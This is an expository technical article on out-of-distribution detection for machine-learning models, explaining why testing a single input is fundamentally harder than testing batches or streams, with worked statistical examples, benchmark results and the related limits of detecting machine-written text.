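# Single-sample out-of-distribution detection: why testing one input differs from testing a stream of samples

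## What does it mean to ask whether one input comes from the training distribution?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the same probability distribution as the model's training data. A trained classifier labels any input of the right format, often with high confidence, even if the input is unlike everything in its training set. Detection is meant to catch such inputs before anyone acts on the label. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017, though statisticians had studied the related problem of outliers for decades.

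One of their examples is a classifier trained on photographs of food. If a user uploads a selfie, the classifier will label it as one of a fixed list of dishes unless a detector rejects it first. The detector has to decide immediately, using only this photograph. In a hospital or a car the stakes are higher but the choice is much the same. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) describes it as abstaining or deferring to a human expert. Most statistical tests of fit work on a collection of observations. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) points out that a test that guards a classifier has to work on one input at a time.

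### The hypothesis test

Write P for the in-distribution, the probability distribution that the training data came from, and Q for an out-distribution, any other distribution that a test input x might come from. Zhang and colleagues state the problem as a choice between two hypotheses:

- Null hypothesis: x is a draw from P.
- Alternative: x is a draw from some Q in a family of distributions that does not include P.

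In most applications, nobody can list that family of distributions. At its broadest, it contains every distribution except P, and any test of one input will do no better than guessing against at least some of them.

A single-sample test is a rule for deciding from x alone whether to reject the null hypothesis. It computes a score, which can be any function of x, and compares it with a threshold. Here the test rejects when the score is above the threshold, though many papers use the opposite convention.

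Suppose a score gives five images from P the values 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and four images from some Q the values 4, 6, 7 and 9. A test that rejects scores above a threshold of 5.5 rejects one of the five images from P, so its false-alarm rate is 20%. It also rejects three of the four images from Q, so its power against this Q is 75%. Raising the threshold to 8.5 removes the false alarm but cuts the power to 25%. Lowering it to 3.5 raises the power to 100%, but the false-alarm rate rises to 40%.

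AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random input from Q scores as more suspicious than a random input from P. In the example, the image from Q scores higher in sixteen of the twenty possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.8. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a score that ranks the two sources the wrong way round has a lower one. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods, but a deployed test has a single threshold. We can estimate the false-alarm rate at that threshold using only held-out images from P, but we need examples from Q to estimate power.

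Papers differ in which inputs they call "positive", so their false positive rates can't be compared directly. Zhang and colleagues count a foreign input as positive, so their false positive rate is the false-alarm rate. Yang and colleagues count an ordinary input as positive. Under their definition, the common benchmark figure "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" is the share of foreign inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the ordinary ones.

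### A question about the source

The null hypothesis concerns where x came from, and the same value can come from either P or Q. Zhang and Wischik (2022) give a simple example in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. P is the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Q also has mean 0 but is much narrower; let its standard deviation be 0.1. Almost every draw from Q lands within 0.3 of zero, where draws from P are also common.

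Now x = 0 arrives. Let α be the share of all inputs that come from Q, and let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of x under the two distributions. Bayes' rule gives the probability that Q was the source:

Pr(source is Q | x) = α q(x) / [α q(x) + (1 − α) p(x)]

At zero, the narrow distribution Q is ten times as dense as P. If half of all inputs come from Q (α = ½), the probability that an input of zero came from Q is 10/11, or 91%. If only one in a hundred inputs comes from Q, the probability is about 9%. If α is ½ but Q is instead a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, the probability for the same input is roughly four in a million. A single-sample test is usually run without knowing Q or α, so failing to reject x does not rule out any source that could have produced such a value.

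The exception is when P and Q never yield the same value. Someone who knew P perfectly could then tell from x alone which distribution it came from. Zhang and colleagues think real image collections are often like this, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from a distribution of animals and vehicles, however many samples they took. They may well be right, but a detector has only an estimate of P.

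### The questions that take its place

Because Q is unknown, researchers tend to replace the question about the source with an easier one, often under the same name. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, complain that this ambiguity lets people believe they have made general progress when it holds only in limited cases.

One substitute is to ask whether x lies in a region where P rarely produces samples. This is outlier detection, and it needs only P. However, rarity does not determine whether x came from P. About 5% of draws from a standard normal distribution lie further than 1.96 from zero, so they are rare even though they come from P. Draws from the narrow Q above are never rare under P, even though they come from a different distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction,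 noting that an anomaly may come from a thinly populated part of the training distribution without any shift.

Another substitute is whether x belongs to a class that the model never learned. Yang and colleagues report that most of the field takes "distribution" to mean the distribution of labels. An input from an unseen class, such as an airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, is a semantic shift. A change in the input's appearance that leaves its label intact, such as a cartoon of a cat or a photograph taken in fog, is a covariate shift. Under this definition, the airplane is out-of-distribution and the cartoon is in-distribution, even though a collection of cartoons has a different distribution from a collection of photographs.

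Researchers disagree about whether a detector should reject covariate shifts. Some hold that a good model should cope with all of them. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a detector should reject some of them, because they damage the input so badly that the task stops making sense, but it concedes that there is no universal definition of where to draw the line. The choice has to depend on the application. Yang and colleagues mention medical imaging as a field where a model should refuse anything that departs from its training data. A phone app that refused every dim photograph, however, would be useless.

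An operator usually wants to know whether the model will get x wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call the inputs on which a given model errs "out of model scope". This set changes when the model changes, even if P stays the same. In their brightness example, a classifier labels 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. A detector that rejects every image at factor 2 discards about four correct answers for each wrong one.

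Guérin and colleagues also simulated a perfect detector, one that rejects every foreign image and accepts every image from P. In the tests with unseen classes, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in at least half of the 18 experiments, because it accepts ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong. Foreign images made up a large part of those test sets, so the detector caught a larger share of the errors than it would if foreign images were rare. If one input in a hundred is foreign and the classifier errs on 6.3% of the others, then 10,000 inputs produce 100 errors on foreign images and about 624 on ordinary ones. The perfect detector catches only the errors on foreign images, which are 14% of the total. Research has been moving towards the failure question, according to *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text.

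Safety engineers also ask whether the system is operating under the conditions it was designed for. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, study software that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. They propose separate monitors for the specified operating conditions (weather, lighting, the aircraft's position), for departure from the training data, and for failure of the model. Their diagram places the training distribution inside the operating conditions, because engineers normally collect training data to represent the specification. They note that, in principle, either can contain cases that the other lacks.

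A single score tends to blur these differences. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on altered photographs, pictures of butterflies and handwritten digits. The detectors separated foreign images from ordinary ones well, but the scores for different kinds of foreign images overlapped heavily, and identifying the kind from the score worked much less well. This matters when one kind calls for cleaning the image and another for retraining the model.

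### One input, a batch or a stream

The single-sample test requires no assumptions about other inputs. The next photograph may come from another user, camera or country without changing the result for the current one.

A batch test gives one verdict on a fixed group of inputs and assumes that they share a source. *Revisiting Flow Generative Models for Group-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jiang, Sun and Yu, 2022) calls this group detection, as opposed to pointwise detection of one input, and stresses that a group can be anomalous while each member looks regular. For example, fifty values in a row within 0.3 of zero would be extremely unlikely under the standard normal distribution, though any one of them is unremarkable. Pointwise detection lacks this extra evidence, which is why it is the harder task, as *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) describes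 it.

Some definitions of "out of distribution" make sense only for groups of inputs. Guérin and colleagues consider calling a set of images out of distribution when the model's accuracy on the set falls below a chosen level. They find this less ambiguous than the usual definitions, but it has no meaning for a single image.

A sequential test updates its evidence after every input in a stream and may raise an alarm at any time. It needs no fixed group of inputs, but a foreign source must keep supplying inputs long enough for the evidence to build up. In *Combine and Conquer*, Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) define a stream as a sequence of observations that are not necessarily independent, divide it into windows, and run a batch test on each window. They also write the incoming distribution as a mixture, with a share 1 − β from P and a share β from elsewhere. At β = 0.01, a window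 of a hundred inputs contains one foreign input on average. It would be correct to conclude that such a window does not follow P, but that would not justify rejecting the other ninety-nine inputs.

A window of inputs can realistically mix known and unknown classes. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) studies small batches in which both arrive together and the same change in the weather affects them all, so the inputs share conditions even though they come from different sources.

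### Generative models and the standard image sets

A natural way to build a score is to model P itself. A generative model learns from training examples to produce new ones like them, and some kinds also assign every possible input a probability or density, known in detection research as the input's likelihood. Autoregressive models compute it by predicting an image piece by piece and multiplying the probabilities. Normalizing flows compute it differently. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) explains their method in detail.

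A flow starts from a simple base distribution, usually a list of independent standard normal numbers, one for each number in the input. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels needs 3,072. A neural network implements a map T that turns such a list of noise, u, into an input x. The map must be invertible and smooth in both directions, so every x corresponds to exactly one u. To find the density of x, the model runs T backwards to recover u and computes

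p(x) = p_base(u) / |det J(u)|, where u = T⁻¹(x)

J(u) is the matrix of partial derivatives of T, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which T stretches a small volume around u. Where T stretches space, the same probability spreads over a larger volume, so the density falls. For example, suppose T(u) = 2u + 3 in one dimension. The input x = 5 then comes from u = 1, where the standard normal density is 0.242. T doubles lengths, so p(5) = 0.242 / 2 = 0.121. Training adjusts T to maximize the average log-likelihood of the training examples. Bomatter and colleagues use a continuous flow, in which T gradually turns noise into an image by following a learned velocity field.

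The obvious score is the negative log-likelihood, −log p(x), which is high where the model's density is low. Whether it also shows which distribution x came from depends on Q.

Researchers test such scores by training on one public image set and treating another as Q, so they know the true source of every image.

| Image set | Content | Format |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 60,000 colour images, 32 × 32 pixels |
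| CIFAR-100 | Animals, plants, objects and scenes, 100 classes | 60,000 colour images, 32 × 32 pixels |
| SVHN | House numbers from Google Street View | 73,257 training and 26,032 test images in colour, 32 × 32 pixels |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | Over 200,000 colour images, often shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels |
| FashionMNIST | Items of clothing | 70,000 greyscale images, 28 × 28 pixels |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 70,000 greyscale images, 28 × 28 pixels |

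CIFAR-10 and SVHN are a standard pair for testing detectors. Separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 is far harder. Jiang and colleagues got results close to chance even when testing groups of images, which they attributed to the similarity of the two datasets. How images are prepared can matter as much as their content. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier detector that separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA with an AUROC of 0.999 when its developers enlarged the smaller images, which made them blurry. When they shrank the larger images instead, the AUROC was 0.502.

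## What do repeated observations add that one input cannot supply?

Not knowing Q limits a single-sample test, but so does overlap between P and Q. Even if P and Q were known exactly, a detector would make mistakes if both could produce the same input. More overlap means more mistakes, and the overlap is smaller for several inputs from the same source, taken together, than for one.

### The most that one input can reveal

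The total variation distance between P and Q, or TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same value. Now let A be the set of inputs that a test rejects. The false-alarm rate is the probability of A under P, and the power is its probability under Q. These two numbers cannot differ by more than TV, so

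power ≤ false-alarm rate + TV(P, Q)

This limit holds for every possible rule, including a neural network trained on unlimited examples from both sources. If TV is 0.1, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate catches at most 15% of inputs from Q. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives an equivalent form: when the two sources are equally common, the lowest error rate any detector can reach is ½(1 − TV).

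For example, let P be the standard normal distribution and let Q be the same curve shifted to a mean of 0.5. The two densities cross at 0.25. A value above 0.25 has probability 0.599 under Q and 0.401 under P, so TV is 0.197. The best test for this pair rejects values above a threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.645 and the power is only 0.13, so the test misses about seven out of eight inputs from Q. The bound allows a power of 0.25, but no test reaches that at this false-alarm rate. The best test meets the bound only when its threshold is lowered to 0.25, and it then rejects 40% of inputs from P.

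### What averaging does

Suppose instead that n independent inputs arrive from one source. The best test for this pair now averages the inputs and rejects if the average is high. Averaging leaves the two means 0.5 apart but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√n. With 25 inputs the standard deviation is 0.2, so the means lie 2.5 standard deviations apart. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate falls to 0.33 and the power rises to 0.80.

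| Inputs | TV between the distributions of the whole group | Bound on power at 5% false alarms | Power of the best test | Lowest error rate, sources equally common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.571 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 21% |
| 25 | 0.789 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.988 | 1 | 0.9996 | 0.6% |

Something similar happens for any two different distributions. If the TV between P and Q is δ, some event has probabilities under P and Q that differ by δ. We can count how many of the n inputs fall in that event and reject P if the count is closer to the number expected under Q. Each of the two error rates is at most exp(−nδ²/2), so the TV between the two distributions of the whole group tends to 1 as n grows. If δ is 0.1, 600 inputs are enough for both error rates to be below 5%. If δ is 0.05, this method needs 2,400. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from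 an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) uses a counting argument of this kind for text.

All of this assumes that the inputs are independent, and real inputs often aren't. A hundred video frames of the same parked car contain little more information than one. In the normal example, if every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.1, part of the variation is shared by all of them, so averaging doesn't remove it. Even with unlimited inputs, the test's power would be only 0.47, the same as with ten independent inputs.

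Large groups can also expose differences that nobody would notice in a single image. *CADet* (Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) compared CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for CIFAR-10 classifiers. It used a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of images within each set to the similarity between the sets. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test distinguished the two collections 15% of the time with sets of 50 images, 70% with 200, and 99.7% with 500. The difference between the collections probably explains why classifiers do worse on CIFAR-10.1, but it is almost no help in identifying which collection a single image came from.

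### One passage or many

The dispute over detecting machine-written text is largely about this bound, with P as the distribution of human writing and Q as the distribution of a language model's output.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned the bound on power into a bound on AUROC. If we plot the power of a test against its false-alarm rate for every threshold, AUROC is the area under the curve. The curve cannot rise above the line "false-alarm rate + TV", nor above 1. The area under that ceiling is

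AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

A TV of 0.1 limits AUROC to 0.595, barely better than chance. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that better language models would lower TV and make reliable detection harder. They estimated a TV of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 for passages of about 300 tokens (words or fragments of words) from GPT-3 models, which are now several generations old. AUROC can be at most 0.68 for a TV of 0.2 and 0.82 for a TV of 0.4.

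Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, answered that a detector can judge a social media account by many posts instead of one. The same formula applies to n posts, using the TV between the distributions of n posts. That TV tends to 1 as n grows, however small it is for one post. They put the number of posts required on the order of 1/TV², where TV is the value for one post. They also say that the best possible test attains the AUROC bound, which slightly overstates its performance. That test reaches the upper limit on power at one threshold and usually falls below it at the others. For the two normal distributions above, the bound is 0.68 for one input and 0.98 for 25, while the best test reaches 0.64 and 0.96.

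Schnell points out that the two results are compatible, because one concerns what happens as the distributions move closer together and the other concerns how much evidence a remaining difference can supply. TV can also be large when there is only one passage. Schnell cites a study of essays for the Graduate Record Examination, a standardized test, in which purpose-built detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly. TV must have been close to 1 for that pair of distributions.

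In practice, the value of pooling texts depends on whether the verdict concerns an account or a single passage. If a bot runs an account, all its posts share a source, so a detector can pool them. But a student accused of having a machine write one essay may have written all the others. Pooling five of the student's essays tests whether the group looks human, which doesn't settle who wrote the disputed one.

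Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, adds that an examiner rarely knows how a given student writes. P is then a family of distributions, one per student, and some may be very close to the machine's. Suppose that 10% of students write within a TV of 0.05 of the machine's output, and that a detector catches 80% of machine-written essays. By the bound, it must flag at least 75% of the honest essays by those students, which is at least 7.5% of all honest essays even if it never flags anybody else's. If the university demands a false-alarm rate of at most 1% for every student, the detector can catch no more than 6% of machine-written essays. Garland chose these figures for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the bound applies to any detector, so a better one would not solve the problem. Garland therefore suggests collecting drafts, oral defences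 or several pieces by the same student.

A single long passage contains many observations, since a detector can average a score over its tokens. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) fitted normal distributions to the scores of a detector that uses the average log-likelihood per token. At 200 tokens, human text had a mean score of −3.46 and machine text −3.00, with standard deviations of 0.42 and 0.46. At 10 tokens, the means were −5.48 and −5.35, and the standard deviations 1.37 and 1.15. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms at each length, these distributions imply that the detector would catch 31% of machine passages at 200 tokens and 3% at 10. The 3% is below the false alarm rate because human scores at 10 tokens are more spread out than machine scores, so more of them land above the threshold.

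The extra tokens also helped less than independent observations would have, because neighbouring words depend on one another and writers differ in ways that persist through a passage. With twenty times as many tokens, the standard deviation of the human scores fell by a factor of 3.3, whereas independent tokens would have cut it by a factor of 4.5.

Machine text may also contain passages indistinguishable from human writing. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) models these as sentences drawn from the human distribution. If half of the machine's sentences come from that distribution, the total variation distance per sentence halves, and by the counting argument a detector needs four times as many sentences.

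### When every member of the group looks ordinary

In the example of the shifted normal distribution, each input carries weak evidence, which adds up across a group. In other cases the usual single-sample test gets no evidence at all. For example, a test against the standard normal that rejects values further than 1.96 from zero will practically never reject a draw from the earlier narrow distribution, which has standard deviation 0.1. Lowering the threshold to any reasonable level would not change this.

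A standard normal value lies within 0.2 of zero with probability 0.159, so ten independent draws all do so with probability 0.159¹⁰, or about 1 in 100 million. Under the narrow distribution, all ten fall in that range 63% of the time.

A single draw contains some of the information needed to detect the narrow source. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.80, and a test that rejects only values within 0.063 of zero has a 5% false-alarm rate and 47% power. But nobody would choose that test without already suspecting a source concentrated at zero. With ten draws, a general test for whether the spread is too large or too small would detect the narrow source almost every time, without requiring a guess about its width.

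Jiang and colleagues mention two practical uses for group tests: finding the Higgs boson in collections of particle collisions, and detecting attacks that flood a network with requests from many machines. They also built an artificial example in which each input is a pair of numbers. Each number follows a standard normal distribution in both P and Q, but the correlation between the two is 0.5 in P and −0.5 in Q. A score based on the likelihood of a single pair under P had an AUROC of 0.57. Their group test, described below, reached 0.67 with 10 pairs, 0.77 with 20 and 0.97 with 100.

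Here too, someone who knew Q could do better with one pair. The best rule is to reject when the two numbers have opposite signs, which happens with probability 1/3 under P and 2/3 under Q. This is still a poor test for most purposes, because it raises a false alarm on a third of pairs drawn from P.

### The typical set

To test a batch without knowing Q, we need a property that nearly all batches from P share, and information theory provides one. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet it turns up only about three times in 100,000 attempts. Nearly every sequence the coin produces has about 90 heads. Each of these sequences is less probable than 100 heads, but there are vastly more of them.

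The typical set makes this idea exact. The entropy H of a distribution is the average value of −log p(x) over draws from it. For a small number ε, a sequence of N independent draws belongs to the typical set if

| average of −log p(x) over the N draws − H | ≤ ε

The coin's entropy H is 0.325, using natural logarithms. A run of 100 heads has an average negative log-probability of 0.105 per flip, so it lies outside the typical set for any ε below 0.22. For any fixed ε, the probability that a sequence of N samples from P falls inside the typical set approaches 1 as N grows.

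A similar effect occurs within one input if it consists of many numbers. A list of 3,072 independent standard normal values, the noise from which a flow makes a small colour image, has its highest density where every value is zero. Yet nearly all such lists lie at a distance of between 53 and 58 from that point. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed this as the reason why some models give foreign images higher likelihoods than their own training data. They also turned the definition into a test for a batch of M inputs:

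1. Train a generative model on images from P and estimate its entropy as the average of −log p(x) over the training images.
2. From 5,000 held-out images, draw 50 batches of M images with replacement. For each batch, compute the absolute difference between its average −log p(x) and the estimated entropy.
3. Set the threshold at the 99% quantile of these 50 differences, which is meant to give a false-alarm rate of 1%.
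4. Compute the same difference for the new batch, and reject the batch if it exceeds the threshold.

The choice of images for the entropy estimate in the first step affected how well the test worked. When Nalisnick and colleagues averaged over images generated by a model of clothing images, the test caught no batches from NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, even at 25 images per batch. It caught all of them when the estimate used the training images instead. The generated images failed because their likelihoods were too spread out. The threshold in the third step is rather rough, because the 99% quantile of only 50 numbers lies close to the largest. The measured false-alarm rates were between 0% and 5%, though the researchers found that using more than 50 batches made little difference.

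A larger batch lowers the threshold for detection, as the narrow normal distribution shows. The entropy of the standard normal is 1.42, while draws from the narrow source have values of −log p(x) close to 0.92, so their average stays about 0.5 from the entropy whatever the batch size. The threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate falls from 2.8 for a single draw to 0.66 for ten and 0.39 for 25. The test therefore misses the narrow source at ten draws and catches it practically every time at 25. In *Typicality-based point OOD detection with contrastive learning*, Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry give the same reason for typicality's poor record on single inputs. If the statistic varies a lot among ordinary inputs, one large deviation could be chance, and only a group of inputs narrows the range of chance deviations.

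In the 2019 experiments, detection often improved greatly as batch size increased. Glow is a normalizing flow, PixelCNN is an autoregressive model, and a variational autoencoder is a generative model whose likelihood must be approximated. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

| Model and training set | Foreign set | Batches of 2 caught | Batches of 10 caught | Batches of 25 caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
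| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Variational autoencoder, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the last row, the test fails completely, and adding images did not help. Under this PixelCNN, the letters and the clothing have almost the same distribution of likelihoods. The test uses only the average of −log p(x), so it cannot separate two sources with the same average, however much data it has. For example, a source that produces only the values +1 and −1 would pass as standard normal, because its average −log p(x) exactly matches the normal's, about 1.42. The theorem that TV tends to 1 is about the inputs themselves, so it doesn't help when a test uses only an average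 that is the same for both sources.

A different statistic can work in such a case. Nalisnick and colleagues also tried the maximum mean discrepancy with a similarity measure derived from the model, and it detected 36% of NotMNIST batches of two images and 100% of batches of ten. On MNIST digits, however, the same test detected only 59% of batches of 25, while the typicality test detected every batch of ten.

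Pooling images into batches also failed on two more pairs of datasets. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the typicality test rejected only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, even at 150 images per batch. The similarity of the two datasets' average likelihoods is enough to explain this. Nalisnick and colleagues instead call CIFAR-10 a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two have different classes. With Glow trained on CelebA faces, the average negative log-likelihood of CIFAR images was closer to the estimated entropy than that of new faces, so any threshold that rejected the CIFAR images would also have rejected the faces.

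### Other ways to compare a batch

Jiang and colleagues compare whole distributions, which avoids the weakness of a single average. Their method runs a flow backwards to turn each image into a list of noise values. If the flow is perfect and the images come from P, these lists are draws from a standard normal distribution in thousands of dimensions. A batch of five or ten images is far too small for a direct comparison in so many dimensions, so they project every list onto one random direction, which leaves one number per image. For images from P, these numbers should follow a one-dimensional standard normal distribution.

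The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap, over all values t, between the share of the batch below t and the share expected below t. For the source that produces only +1 and −1, this gap is at least 0.34. That is enough to reject the standard normal at the 5% level with twenty draws, though the typicality test's average would never reveal the mismatch. Jiang and colleagues average the distance over 50 or more random directions.

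Real flows are imperfect, so the noise values of ordinary images do not quite follow the normal curve. A second version of the test therefore compares the batch with the projected training images. For Glow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, comparing with the normal curve gave an AUROC of 0.10 for batches of five and 0.01 for batches of ten. The CIFAR-10 images fit the curve better than the model's own training images did, so pooling more images made the detector more consistently wrong. Comparing with the training images gave an AUROC of 0.92 for batches of five and 0.99 for batches of ten.

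When RealNVP, another flow, was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the second version had an AUROC of 0.83 for batches of five and 0.98 for batches of ten, compared with 0.16 for the likelihood of a single image. Against LSUN, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes, the gain was much smaller, from 0.62 to 0.70. These comparisons somewhat favour the second version, because Jiang and colleagues chose the training length that suited it best.

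Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, found that batch normalization, a standard component of neural networks, can help detect out-of-distribution inputs. A batch normalization layer subtracts a mean from its input values and divides by a standard deviation. During training, it computes both from the current batch. After training, it normally uses stored values from the training data, so each input's result no longer depends on the other inputs in the batch. Song and colleagues switched the layers back to training mode and recomputed the likelihoods.

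Negative log-likelihood is given here in bits per dimension, where a higher number means a less likely image. With its stored statistics, a RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10 scored 3.48 on CIFAR-10 and 2.44 on SVHN, so the model assigned higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of images it was trained on. In training mode, the CIFAR-10 score rose only to 3.51, while the SVHN score rose to 11.10.

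One method scores an individual image by placing it in batches of 64, first with mostly training images and then with mostly images from the test source. The score depends on how much the image's likelihood changes between the two. The AUROC for SVHN was 1.00, compared with 0.07 for the ordinary likelihood, and for ImageNet it rose from 0.51 to 0.98. Every image gets its own score, but this is not a single-sample test because the score depends on the other images in the batch. When images from the test source made up at most 15% of the batch instead of 90%, the AUROC for ImageNet fell to 0.74. The other test-source images also all came from the same out-of-distribution dataset, which may not happen in a real stream.

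The test in *CADet* needs fewer images. Guille-Escuret and colleagues used features from a network trained to recognize altered versions of the same photograph to compare small sets of images with sets from ImageNet. They calibrated the result by repeatedly comparing ImageNet photographs with each other. ImageNet-O contains objects from classes outside ImageNet, and the iNaturalist images they used show only plants.

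| Images in the set | AUROC, ImageNet-O | AUROC, iNaturalist plants |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.995 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.995 |

Guille-Escuret and colleagues nevertheless consider the method impractical for most real uses, because an operator rarely has a set of images known to share a source. They then developed a detector for single images.

### New objects or a new mix of familiar ones

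Guille-Escuret and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for the excellent results on plants, which is that twenty pictures of plants resemble each other far more than twenty pictures drawn from all of ImageNet. The test responds to that resemblance, so it might well flag twenty photographs of dogs too, even though ImageNet contains many dogs.

This is a general problem with batch tests. If P is CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, ten independent draws will all be ships once in ten billion batches. A good batch test should reject such a batch, and rightly, because it is not a random sample from P. But a camera pointed at a harbour will produce such a batch every day, and a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 should classify its images correctly.

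In the earlier example with two normal distributions, Q could be a familiar class. Suppose that the scores of ordinary photographs roughly follow the standard normal curve, and that those of ships, a class the model has learned, follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 0.5. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would reject a single ship 13% of the time and a batch of 100 ships 99.96% of the time. A larger batch makes an alarm more likely, even though every image in it belongs to a familiar class.

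Benchmarks seldom show how a batch test responds to a run of images from one familiar class, such as ships. Nalisnick and colleagues measured false alarms on random batches from the familiar collection, which contain roughly the usual mix of classes. We cannot infer from a 1% false-alarm rate on those batches how often a run of ships would trigger an alarm. Such an alarm may still be useful to an operator who wants to know whether the surroundings have changed, but it is nearly irrelevant to deciding whether to trust the label on one photograph.

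One remedy is to compare the batch with each class separately. Keshtmand and colleagues do this with groups of ten test images that have similar features. They compute typical values for every class and keep the score for the class that fits best, so a group of ships only has to match the ship class. But a group that mixes several familiar classes may fit none of them. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, as the foreign set, the AUROC was 0.78. When the two sets were swapped, it was 0.51. They suggest it was lower because, with so many classes in the training set, the ten images in a group often belonged to different ones.

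## Can any test of a single input catch every kind of unfamiliar source?

Zhang and colleagues proved in 2021 that every single-input score fails to detect some out-distributions, even if its designer knows P exactly. The proof relies on the fact that a score reduces an input to one number, and different inputs can get the same number.

### The blind spot in every score

Let P be a fair six-sided die and let the score be −log p(x). Every face has probability 1/6, so every roll scores 1.79. A loaded die that always lands on six also scores 1.79 every time, so no threshold can separate the two dice.

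Proposition 1 of Zhang and colleagues generalizes this to any score φ(x), including one that uses full knowledge of P. It requires only that, for a set of scores that P produces with positive probability, knowing the score leaves some uncertainty about the input. Then there is a Q, different from P, against which the test's power equals its false-alarm rate at every threshold, so its AUROC is 0.5.

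The proof constructs such a Q:

1. Group all possible inputs by their score.
2. In the groups that contain more than one possible input, choose some of the inputs and make them less probable, by a factor λ between 0 and 1.
3. Rescale each group so that its total probability is the same as before.

Q and P now differ within the groups, but the scores have the same distribution under both. The test therefore rejects the same share of inputs from Q as from P, whatever range of scores it rejects.

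Images easily meet the condition because a score reduces 3,072 numbers to one. A score that gives every input its own value, such as φ(x) = x for a single real number, does not meet it. But any fixed threshold still has the same problem, because the verdict has only two values. For example, a source might draw from the standard normal and drop the minus signs. The earlier test, which rejects values further than 1.96 from zero, would reject 5% of that source's values, the same share as for the standard normal.

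Using several scores helps, but the same construction still works if different inputs can share the whole list of scores. Jaziri and colleagues extended the proposition to show that at least two different out-distributions have the same distribution of scores as P. A single score therefore can't distinguish those two from each other either, which is partly why they argue for computing many statistics per image.

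The proposition does not imply that some source escapes every score. For example, a test that rejects sixes always catches the loaded die, although it also rejects one in six rolls of the fair die.

### A source in two quadrants

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the result with pairs of numbers (x₁, x₂). Under P, the two numbers are independent standard normals, so the density of a pair depends only on its distance from (0, 0). A pair from Q is a pair from P with the sign of x₂ flipped if the two numbers have opposite signs. Every pair from Q therefore lies in the first or third quadrant, where Q's density is twice P's.

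Flipping a sign does not change a pair's distance from (0, 0), so −log p(x) has the same distribution under P and Q, and a test based on it does no better than guessing. The typicality score also fails because it depends on the input only through −log p(x).

Someone who knew Q could do better, but not by much. Since Q is at most twice as dense as P anywhere, the power of any single-sample test is at most twice its false-alarm rate. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate catches at most 10% of pairs from Q. A test that catches all pairs from Q must reject every pair with matching signs, which includes half of all pairs from P. The best possible AUROC is 0.75.

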